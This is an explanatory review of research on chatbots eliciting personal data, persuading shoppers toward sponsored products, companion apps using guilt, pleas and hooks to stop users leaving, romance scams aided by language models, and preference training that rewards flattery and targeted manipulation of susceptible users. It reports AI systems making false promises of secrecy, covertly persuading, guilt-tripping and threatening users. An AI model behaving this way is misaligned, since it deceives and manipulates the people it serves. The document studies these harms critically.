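Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a plain form that invited people to share details before the chat in return for a more personal experience. Only 24% filled in anything, whereas more than 90% told the three prying chatbots something. Part of the gap may arise because a chatbot can keep asking, whereas a form asks only once. The largest of the three models drew out more than the two smaller ones. Users noticed that it asked for a lot, often several things at once, but rated it no riskier.

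### "Won't tell a soul"

Zhan's team built its chatbots for the experiment, but a commercial product has made a similar promise of confidentiality. The researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who compiled the taxonomy of 37 dark patterns tried Meta's AI chatbots. 404 Media reports that one invited them to "spill the tea" and told them their secret was safe. When they asked it to promise not to tell, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul."

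A chatbot can't keep a promise to keep a secret the way a friend can, because the company that runs it already has the user's message by the time the chatbot replies. 404 Media reports that the information may also go to third parties. The promise is therefore false even if the chatbot never repeats the secret in another conversation.

The exchange documents a cue, a promise of secrecy, that appeals to people's familiar tendency to confide in those who promise not to tell. It doesn't establish the other two parts of a hack. The people typing were researchers with no secret to share, so the exchange doesn't show how often the chatbot makes this promise or how many users confide because of it. It also isn't evidence that anyone at Meta wanted the line. "Cross my heart" is the usual answer to "you promise?", and a model trained on human conversation may produce it without being instructed to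 collect secrets, though Meta would still receive any secret the user shared.

Chatbots can also draw out personal information without making false promises. According to 404 Media, the researchers found that chatbots store data by default, encourage users to share more so that the chatbot can remember it, and press for further details before giving a full answer. Memory encourages sharing because it is useful. Someone who has told a chatbot about her allergies doesn't have to repeat them when she asks for a recipe. Each detail she adds improves the product for her, but also adds to the company's record of her. When a chatbot asks for details before answering, users often can't tell whether the question is one a good doctor would ask or is prying.

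Companies differ in what they do with the record. Zhan and colleagues note that developers use conversations to train later models, which can memorise personal details and reproduce them for someone else. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company uses conversations to choose ads, matching advertisers' submissions with, among other things, the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats.

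A short conversation can be enough to build a profile for advertisers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an advertising chatbot in which a language model inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from at most half an hour of chat.

Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, argue that this makes human-like design profitable in itself. They say that people who treat their exchanges with a chatbot as a relationship give it data more often and more accurately, and become less supportive of regulating the company behind it. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. In the trial by Zhan's team, people lied less to the sympathetic chatbot than to the blunt ones, which supports the claim about accuracy. The claim about regulation has no comparable test.

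### Steering a purchase

A search engine lists its sponsored results as separate items, which shoppers can learn to skip. A chatbot writes a single answer, and the same model chooses and describes the products. It can favour a sponsor by recommending the sponsor's product outright. It can also upsell, for example by saying that the cheap headphones tend to break and then describing a more expensive pair at length. Or it can mention a brand in passing, in a reply about something else, so that the user doesn't recognise the mention as an advertisement.

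*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well this works. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked the shoppers whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of the answers, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

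| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

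Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no statistically clear difference to what people bought, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them made a very large difference with all five models. On this evidence, people are much more open to buying what a chatbot argues for than what it merely lists first.

The chatbots argued mostly by disparaging the other books. They also praised the sponsored books and used 67 more words on average to describe them. But sponsored choices were most strongly associated with conversations in which the model attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was also associated with success. These are correlations, because Salvi and colleagues let the models choose their own tactics. A reader who was easy to persuade may also have led the model to use more of these tactics.

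Only 22% of the shoppers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. The warning and the labels helped people identify the promoted books, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, and the labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. Labels may therefore help a little, but they clearly didn't stop the persuasion.

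Whether the shoppers lost anything is harder to say. Each could keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced shoppers, but similar quality among the books could also explain the result. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, and sponsorship was random, so a shopper whom the chatbot steered probably ended up with a book about as good as any other, at the rival author's expense. A sponsored loan or insurance policy that was worse than its competitors would harm the buyer, but the experiment did not test one. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points among shoppers who had used a persuasive chatbot and barely changed among those who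 had used the search page.

Tang and colleagues found that people also often miss advertisements inside ordinary answers. Their 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads or with labelled ones. Even with the label on the screen, about half noticed no advertising. Many saw a product mentioned in an answer but didn't think of it as an ad. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with none, but called the practice manipulative and intrusive once they learned of it. Several people who suspected something asked the chatbot about it and ignored the label, which suggests that the corner of the screen is the wrong place for one.

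A wary user can reduce a chatbot's bias towards sponsored products by asking for a table, which makes it harder to skimp on the alternatives. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding such a request, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, removed the bias in all twelve models tested. The exception was sponsored products that are themselves harmful, for which teaching users to ask better questions is no remedy. The tests involved no shoppers, though, and the request only helps users who think to make it, which most shoppers in the book experiment saw no reason to do.

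### Does a human-like chatbot get more money?

The book experiment varied the chatbot's goal but not its personality. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did roughly the reverse. In this study, 76 students talked to a chatbot on an animal charity's website. For half of them, the chatbot had an avatar, called itself Benji, and said that it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. The others got a plain greeting. The chatbot then appealed with either statistics or a sad story about a cat, and asked how much of a possible $10 raffle prize the student would donate.

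Benji raised no more money than the nameless version. When the appeal relied on statistics, students thought less of the chatbot if it had a name and a past. But the experiment was a poor test of generosity, because about 82% of the students offered the whole $10, leaving almost no room for donations to rise. They were also giving away a prize they hadn't yet won. A researcher in another room typed the replies from a script, so the experiment is also weak evidence of what a language model could do by adapting its appeal. Novozhilova and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which a name made people more likely to donate and another in which human-like language put them off.

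The null result agrees with the trust game that Schimmelpfennig's team ran, where human-like cues also made no difference. Together with the book experiment, it suggests that spending depends much more on what a chatbot argues for than on how human it seems. It is encouraging that a friendly manner alone doesn't appear to make people spend more, but this also means that making a chatbot sound less human would do little to stop it from selling.

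### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising in chatbots has moved from experiments to commercial products. By 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalise ads, as Tang and colleagues noted. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and less than 200 days later they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October more than 100,000 had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the ads' reach at 89 countries.

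The ads appear on the free tier and on Go, the low-cost subscription. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a dedicated language model works out from several turns of the conversation what the user is trying to do, and an auction among advertisers then decides which ad appears. In October the company added picture ads, which appear on the screen while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). People on the free tier can refuse ads, but OpenAI then gives them fewer daily messages.

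OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It labels every ad and separates it from the reply. During the early test, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had no access to the ads unless a user shared one, and that advertisers received only aggregate figures such as views and clicks.

If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT resembles the neutral chatbot in the book experiment much more than the persuasive one. The 61% figure then describes what a chatbot could do for advertisers, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT does it. But while the promise keeps ads out of the answers, the choice of ads still depends on what the user has been typing. Someone who tells ChatGPT about her debts because it seems discreet is therefore also disclosing them to a system used to sell advertising.

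NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* doubts that the separation can last. If a company trained a model to bring in advertising revenue, users could not tell whether its answers put accuracy first. The critique also questions how ChatGPT could reliably recognise the "sensitive topics" near which OpenAI has promised not to advertise, given the range of personal questions people send it. The first worry is about what a company might do, not anything OpenAI has done, but it is reasonable because the neutral and persuasive chatbots in the book experiment differed only in an instruction that shoppers could not see. Salvi and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour, which would let outsiders check a promise they now have to take on trust.

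### The fake friend dilemma

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) names the situation in which people trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs. It divides the harms into covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging (small pushes towards a choice) and surveillance. In each case, the user's trust gives the provider power over her. The better the chatbot seems to look after her, the less reason she has to check its advice or hold back what she tells it, and a provider with other goals can gain more as a result. Trusting the chatbot less protects her but also makes it less useful.

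Parts of this argument are well supported. Shoppers mostly failed to notice that a chatbot was steering them, and people told the truth to a sympathetic chatbot that was collecting their details. The role of friendliness is less well supported. In the experiments so far, a warmer or more human-like chatbot has not reliably earned more trust, and the chatbots that sold the most books used sales arguments, without any long acquaintance with the buyer. People may need months of use before they trust a chatbot's advice as much as a friend's, and each of these experiments lasted a single session.

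Another objection, that people deal with divided loyalties all the time, is strongest for products that keep their advertising visibly separate. Shoppers know that a shop assistant may be on commission, and most buy shoes without coming to harm, but they also know they are in a shop. The objection is much weaker when advertising is hidden in a chatbot's answer, because the sales pitch looks the same as the help, and the same assistant may have been helping the user with a cover letter ten minutes earlier.

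### Criminals with the same tools

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking victims whom the syndicates had forced to take part. The researchers mapped one operation of about 300 people, in which 87% of the staff only found targets and won their trust by text. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

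All 34 scam insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could win trust unaided. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted by text with two new acquaintances, a person and a model posing as one, without knowing that one was a model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human with 18%. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the model, and one afterwards called it "my new friend".

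The sample was so small that the difference amounts to about ten volunteers against four. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, and a professional scammer would probably have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The experiment makes it credible that a language model can build rapport as well as an ordinary person, but it doesn't measure how many people such a model could defraud.

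The volunteers liked the model for qualities that the maker of a companion app would want in its product. They described a good listener who was always pleasant company, and one called the chats "almost addictive". The crucial difference is that the volunteers, unlike a companion app's customers, thought they were talking to a person. What the app sells is also usually real.

Software that reads only the messages has trouble detecting that difference. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated scam conversations, all from the stage before any request for money. The filters correctly identified none of them. The few alarms they raised were mistakes, such as flagging a teasing compliment as harassment. The team suggests that filters should track whole conversations and look for intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to finance. Such a filter might well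 also flag a companion app that becomes affectionate in the first week and offers a paid tier in the second.

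## How companion products use emotional attachment to keep people talking

A company that sells companionship wants its customers to stay. Researchers have recorded companion apps sending pleas, flirtatious messages and further questions when a user tries to leave, and one team has measured how much longer these messages keep people talking.

### Comfort, care and the awkwardness of leaving

Frightened or unhappy people look for comfort, and over time they may come to rely on one person for it. Psychologists call this bond attachment, a stricter use of the word than the everyday one. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* gives four signs of it. An attached person wants to stay close to the other (proximity maintenance), turns to them for comfort under stress (safe haven), feels secure enough in the bond to explore the world (secure base), and suffers when they are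 gone (separation distress). Someone who uses an app for hours a day and calls it a friend may show all four signs or only the first.

People also tend to look after those who seem to need them. The same article summarises a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that companion apps appeal to both impulses by offering care and appearing to need it. A user who came for comfort can therefore end up feeling responsible for the app's apparent feelings.

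People usually end a conversation by signalling that it is time to go and waiting for the other person to accept, because walking off before that is rude. The same etiquette may apply to closing a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched past conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". It found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Among the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. A user who says goodbye gives the software a chance to respond before she leaves.

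### Patterns that work through a relationship

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes designs that use people's impulse to form and look after relationships to make them serve the product's interests over their own. A simple, older example is "confirmshaming", in which the button for declining an offer carries a label such as "No, I like paying full price". According to a study reported by Neuroscience News, chatbot companies' "guilt-tripping" account-deletion messages feed users' dependence. Someone at a company normally writes and approves such labels and fixed messages, but a chatbot composes its sentences as it goes, so its maker may never have seen them.

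Hiniker and colleagues list seven patterns in chatbots: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to keep talking, seeking care from them, validating them excessively, and gaslighting them into doubting their own judgment. The examples come from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own test conversations with Character.AI personas. The team also suggests how a company could make money from each pattern, though some of these suggestions are guesses about the future, such as a premium companion that shares its darkest secrets.

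*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the fullest account of how these patterns feel to a user. It draws on interviews with 16 people from seven countries, each of whom had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Twelve also chose screenshots of key moments in their chats to share, such as a bedtime conversation, and another shared the whole log. Six had their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so the patterns also occur outside apps sold for romance.

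Several companions claimed to need their users. When one woman told her companion "I love you" in the morning, it asked over and over whether she meant it, and she "kept swearing" that she did. A man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user whose companion begs not to be abandoned. The user sometimes comforts it and sometimes presses "regenerate" for a different reply, then feels bad about erasing the first one.

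Companions also escalated the intimacy. One woman's relationship with Claude began when it added a line of thanks to the end of an essay. Chen and Hiniker quote the line as thanking "my human partner", which could mean a collaborator, but Hiniker and colleagues, apparently describing the same woman, quote it as "my human romantic partner". When she asked what it had written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Two other women told their companions to stop turning conversations towards sex, but neither companion stopped for long, and one said that sexuality was part of his nature.

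Some companions message users first. One participant said hers did so from time to time, and she suspected the platform of nudging her to chat. Another was visiting her human boyfriend's city when her companion sent notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". Only these two people described the practice, but it is better evidence of deliberate design than a needy remark is. A language model writes only when other software calls on it, so someone at the company must have decided that characters would send notifications, even if nobody chose the jealous wording.

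Other patterns delay the end of a conversation or relationship. Companions ended nearly every message with a question. One told a user leaving for school to come back that night and report how his day had gone. A woman who planned to delete Replika after an exam said that its farewell "made me second-guess everything". In the worst case, a Character.AI character told a woman what to wear, then threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him. Another user had based the character on a figure in a novel who has a mental illness. The threat still frightened the woman, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

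One woman's account gives the clearest link to money. Her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. Her account includes all four parts of a hack: the wish to make up after a quarrel, a quarrel that triggers it, the extra messages, and the company's income from them. It doesn't show that the company made the character quarrelsome to sell messages.

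The same 16 people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) also reported feeling better, having fewer symptoms of mental disorders and learning social skills, but they said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit. One lonely traveller sent her companion a photo of where she was, and he recommended a nearby restaurant where he claimed to have eaten on a business trip. She felt less alone, even though she knew he had made up the trip.

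The study doesn't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted publicly about their relationships. Most participants chose their own screenshots, and people remember a suicide threat better than an uneventful goodnight. The workshop paper shares interview material with the study, so its examples don't independently confirm the findings. Chen and Hiniker also conclude that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but interviews with users can only show that companions have this effect, not that their designers intended it.

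### What the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas's team tested apps directly to find out how often they try to keep users talking after a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of five companion apps and another 200 from Flourish, a wellness app. Two of the researchers checked every reply for six tactics, which the team calls emotional manipulation.

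| App | Replies that used a tactic | Income at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 of 200 (59%) | Advertising and paid extras |
| Talkie | 114 of 200 (57%) | Advertising and paid extras |
| Replika | 62 of 200 (31%) | Paid extras |
| Character.AI | 53 of 200 (26.5%) | Paid extras |
| Chai | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | Advertising and paid extras |
| Flourish | 0 of 200 | Neither |

Across the five companion apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic. The paper's closing discussion overstates this as "nearly half". Its abstract also describes "1,200 real farewells", though only the apps' side of the conversations was real.

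The most common tactic, found in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Replies also claimed that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer questions (20%), hinted that the user would miss something (16%) or used language of physical restraint (13%). In 3%, the companion carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The shares total slightly more than 100%, evidently because some replies counted under more than one tactic.

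The two coders almost always agreed, but the label "manipulation" covers a wide range of behaviour, from "You're leaving already?" to a character grabbing the user's arm. A friend might say the first just because they want a bit more company. For readers who wouldn't call that remark manipulative, the 37% figure is an upper bound.

The differences between apps are also hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen, so the rates depend on which characters happened to be popular. Advertising doesn't explain the ranking, because the two apps with the highest rates and the one with the lowest all carried ads. Flourish's 200 ordinary goodbyes show that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But Flourish differs from the others in its purpose, its income and its legal form as a public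 benefit corporation, and any of these might explain its clean record.

### "Before you go"

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They paid 1,161 American adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4. When the time was up, a pop-up told participants to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. Five copied the apps' tactics, and the sixth was a plain goodbye. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

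The table's last column comes from a later experiment, in which 1,137 other people each saw one of the replies in a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
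| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics increased the number of messages, the number of words and the time spent. The "one more thing" hook had the largest effect. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that such tactics raised engagement up to 14-fold, but the ratio looks dramatic because people who received a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The hook added between three and four messages, averaging about five words each, and less than a minute and a half of extra time.

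Comparing the hook with a plain goodbye may also overstate the effect of emotional pressure. The goodbye closed the conversation, while the hook left something unsaid that people could learn only by replying. No group received a friendly question without emotional pressure, such as whether the user had enjoyed the chat, so some of the extra messages may come from the habit of replying when someone expects a reply.

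To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them to rate how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, then estimated how much of each effect each feeling explained. Curiosity helped to explain the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people objected quickly and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. Participants rated their feelings after they had finished, so their memory of them may partly reflect what they had gone on to do.

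In the conversations, people often seemed to be trying to leave politely. The researchers read 250 in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% replied courteously, 31% showed curiosity and 15% objected. Even after Jessie grabbed them by the arm, 44% of those who replied stayed polite, and one offered to talk again after eight in the evening. Others were less gentle. When a companion begged one person to stay, they told it, with a "lol", that it was about to stop existing.

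Reeves and Nass's theory of automatic good manners would predict this politeness without guilt. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers read the conversations of people who had replied and did not measure whether politeness made them stay. People who felt no need to be polite may have closed the window without replying.

In a third experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,160 American adults chatted with Jessie for either five or fifteen minutes before saying goodbye. The hook worked again, and equally well after the shorter chat. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged. The tactic apparently doesn't depend on an existing friendship, but the experiment provides little evidence about how it would affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt in particular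 might matter more in such longer relationships.

The experiments have other limits. Participants were doing a paid task, and a pop-up, rather than a real commitment such as a bus to catch, prompted them to leave. Paid participants have reason to finish quickly, which could make the effects look smaller than they are in daily life. They may also keep answering because they think the study requires it, which would make the effects look larger. The paper is still a working paper, and Chen and Hiniker cited it as a preprint in September 2026. The same team's third experiment repeats the result for the hook, but outside researchers have not yet confirmed the other results.

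### Design or role-play?

The audit recorded the apps' messages but not what caused them. De Freitas and colleagues say the behaviour could come from optimising the model, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a product. Training for engagement could lead a model to produce clingy replies without anyone instructing it to. A model trained on many love stories has also learned how possessive lovers respond to goodbyes, and it will write similar responses for any character whose description calls for them.

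The apps' manipulative farewells look more like undirected role-play than a plan. Pleas of need made up 21% of the manipulative replies in the apps, yet "Please don't leave, I need you!" gained the fewest messages in the experiment and put people off almost as much as the arm-grabbing did. People who saw it also spoke worse of the fictional app and were more willing to say that its maker deserved to be sued. The hook gained the most messages and raised none of these risks, but it made up only 16% of the apps' manipulative replies. A company that had carefully tuned its farewells for profit would presumably have used the hook much more and the begging much less.

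The ranking suggests which farewells commercial pressure would favor if companies began to test them systematically. It is not proof, because strangers might shrug off a plea that would work on someone who has grown fond of the character. A company may also measure how long people stay without asking how they felt about it. Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but the hook made them no more inclined to quit. Complaints and cancellations may therefore discourage a company from making its companion beg or threaten, but not from using the hook.

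### Stein's "attachment hacking"

Zak Stein, a researcher who founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, thinks the danger goes far beyond keeping users in a conversation longer. In *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis*, an interview published in January 2026 by the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, he argues that social media exploited attention, while companions exploit attachment, which shapes who people are. People learn to trust others and manage their own emotions through their closest relationships, especially in childhood. In Stein's view, replacing these relationships with software damages a person's capacity for them.

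According to the group's write-up, *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, Stein is less worried about the delusions and suicides that make headlines than about "subclinical attachment disorders", in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with friends, partners or parents, without becoming ill enough for a diagnosis. He answers the objection that children have always loved teddy bears by saying that a bear never tries to convince a child it is real, and that it helps her learn to soothe herself until her mother comes back. A healthy child, he says, will choose her mother over the bear.

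Stein bases his argument on dozens of cases, for which he examined chat transcripts and interviewed the people affected. This is a reasonable way to discover a harm and get an idea of how it develops. But it can't support the claim that millions of people are quietly developing the same condition, because everyone in these cases had already been harmed. A disorder that falls below the threshold for diagnosis also has to be measured some other way, and the write-up doesn't include one. A preference for a chatbot's company might damage someone's relationships or result from relationships that were already bad.

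### Attachment, addiction or neither

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* questions whether these bonds are attachment at all. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined what 12 studies had measured. They accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show either attachment in the strict sense, with its four functions, or a distinct behavioural addiction.

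The definitions matter when interpreting one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. Feeling supported is part of having a safe haven, but it doesn't show whether the students would suffer if the app disappeared, or whether the app gave them the confidence to go out and meet people.

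In his May 2026 paper, De Freitas applies the same four signs and reaches the opposite conclusion, that users of companions show all of them. HBS AI Institute gives two of his examples. In one study, 14 Replika users fitted the app into daily routines such as lunch or the time before bed, which is fair evidence that people seek proximity. In another, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, but closeness is not one of the four signs. Because the findings come from different studies, they can't show that any one person's bond has all four.

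The secure base matters most to exploitation because a parent who provides one makes it easier for a child to leave, whereas the farewell tactics make leaving harder. One woman in the diary study told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people. It agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." The reply could have been encouragement or a way to keep her talking to the app, depending on whether she went out.

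Researchers' measures don't settle the matter either. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale of attachment to AI that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. It covers emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact, and moral regard for the AI, so a person could score high without showing all four signs. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) identified "emotional attachment" in about a fifth of the posts about Character.AI that it analysed, but it defined attachment as emotional dependency, which is the blurring of terms that Impram's team complains about. Some of those posts described intense grief when a chatbot became inaccessible, which looks like separation distress.

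The review also has weaknesses. Its list of studies was rebuilt after the logs of the original search were lost, and isn't presented as complete. The studies date from 2010 to 2025 and include research on robots and scripted chatbots, so only some of them concern the kind of companion that people use now. A good deal of attachment could also exist even though the 12 studies have not demonstrated it. For now, the review is a good reason not to treat Stein's claim as established fact, but it gives no reason to think the claim is false.

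The case against manipulative farewells does not depend on whether companions create true attachment. The hook kept people talking even though they had known Jessie for five minutes and had no attachment to her. Curiosity and good manners are enough to keep people in conversations they have said they want to end. If companions do create true attachment, a plea to stay might be much more powerful than the experiments suggest.

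Addiction requires more than heavy use. Dolan describes problematic use as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. Using a chatbot for reassurance meets none of these criteria by itself. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists, though some researchers have adapted criteria from other behavioural addictions. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue for treating heavy chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework, but they do not test this proposal.

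Stein rejects the comparison with addiction for a different reason. He thinks cutting people off from a companion treats the problem as a bad habit, when it is closer to a bad relationship. He advises families to avoid ultimatums, gradually point out how the product manipulates the person, and expect grief. No trial has tested this advice, but some users' accounts partly support it. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, deleting the app had mixed results. People hooked on role-play did well with substitutes such as writing fan fiction, while those who had treated the chatbot as a companion did best when they reconnected with old friends or made new ones.

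## How training on user approval produces flattery and manipulation

Training can make a companion app cling to users who say goodbye, even if no one at the company asked for that behavior. The makers of the leading chatbots use preference training, which adjusts a model to produce more of the replies that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. People give high ratings to replies that help them, but also to replies that merely please them, and the rating doesn't show the difference. The best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

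### Preference training, step by step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has learned to continue text, and trains it on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or by existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning, which is a loop:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes several replies.
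2. One or more reward signals score each reply.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

People can't read every reply in such a loop, so developers often collect a smaller number of human judgments and train a second model to predict them. That second model then scores the replies. OpenAI combines signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

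When the score is a rating, training searches for the model settings θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the reply that a model with settings θ writes, r(x, y) is the rating of that reply, and E means the average over all prompts and replies. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but training still pushes the model toward replies with higher ratings.

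The formula leaves out the user's later welfare, W(x, y), which is the difference the reply makes to her life over the following months. Training raises W only to the extent that r tracks it. The two stay close when someone asks for code and runs it before rating the answer. They can diverge when she asks whether to leave her husband, because she can rate the reply within seconds but may live with the consequences for years.

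### When it pays to single people out

Suppose that an honest reply wins approval 70% of the time, whoever the user is. A manipulative reply puts most people off, so among 98% of users its approval falls to 40%. The other 2% are susceptible to it, and among them approval rises to 95%. A model could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.700 |
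| Manipulative with everyone | 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.411 |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.705 |

If the model can't tell users apart, it gets far more approval by being honest than by manipulating everyone. But if it can, it gets the most approval by manipulating the susceptible 2% and being honest with everyone else. Training on approval therefore favours a model that can recognise susceptible users.

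The model doesn't have to be very good at recognizing susceptible users. Manipulating a susceptible user raises approval by 0.25, and manipulating anyone else lowers it by 0.30. Manipulation therefore raises expected approval whenever the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%.

Average approval rises by only half a percentage point, which a company tracking overall satisfaction could easily miss. The chatbot would also be honest with most testers. But training scores each reply separately, and with a susceptible user the manipulative reply scores 25 points higher. The numbers are invented, and the example shows only that the incentive exists. A real model would also have to happen to produce the manipulative reply during training, and the conversation would have to contain some sign that the user is susceptible.

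### Models that learned to target

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training would produce such a policy. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

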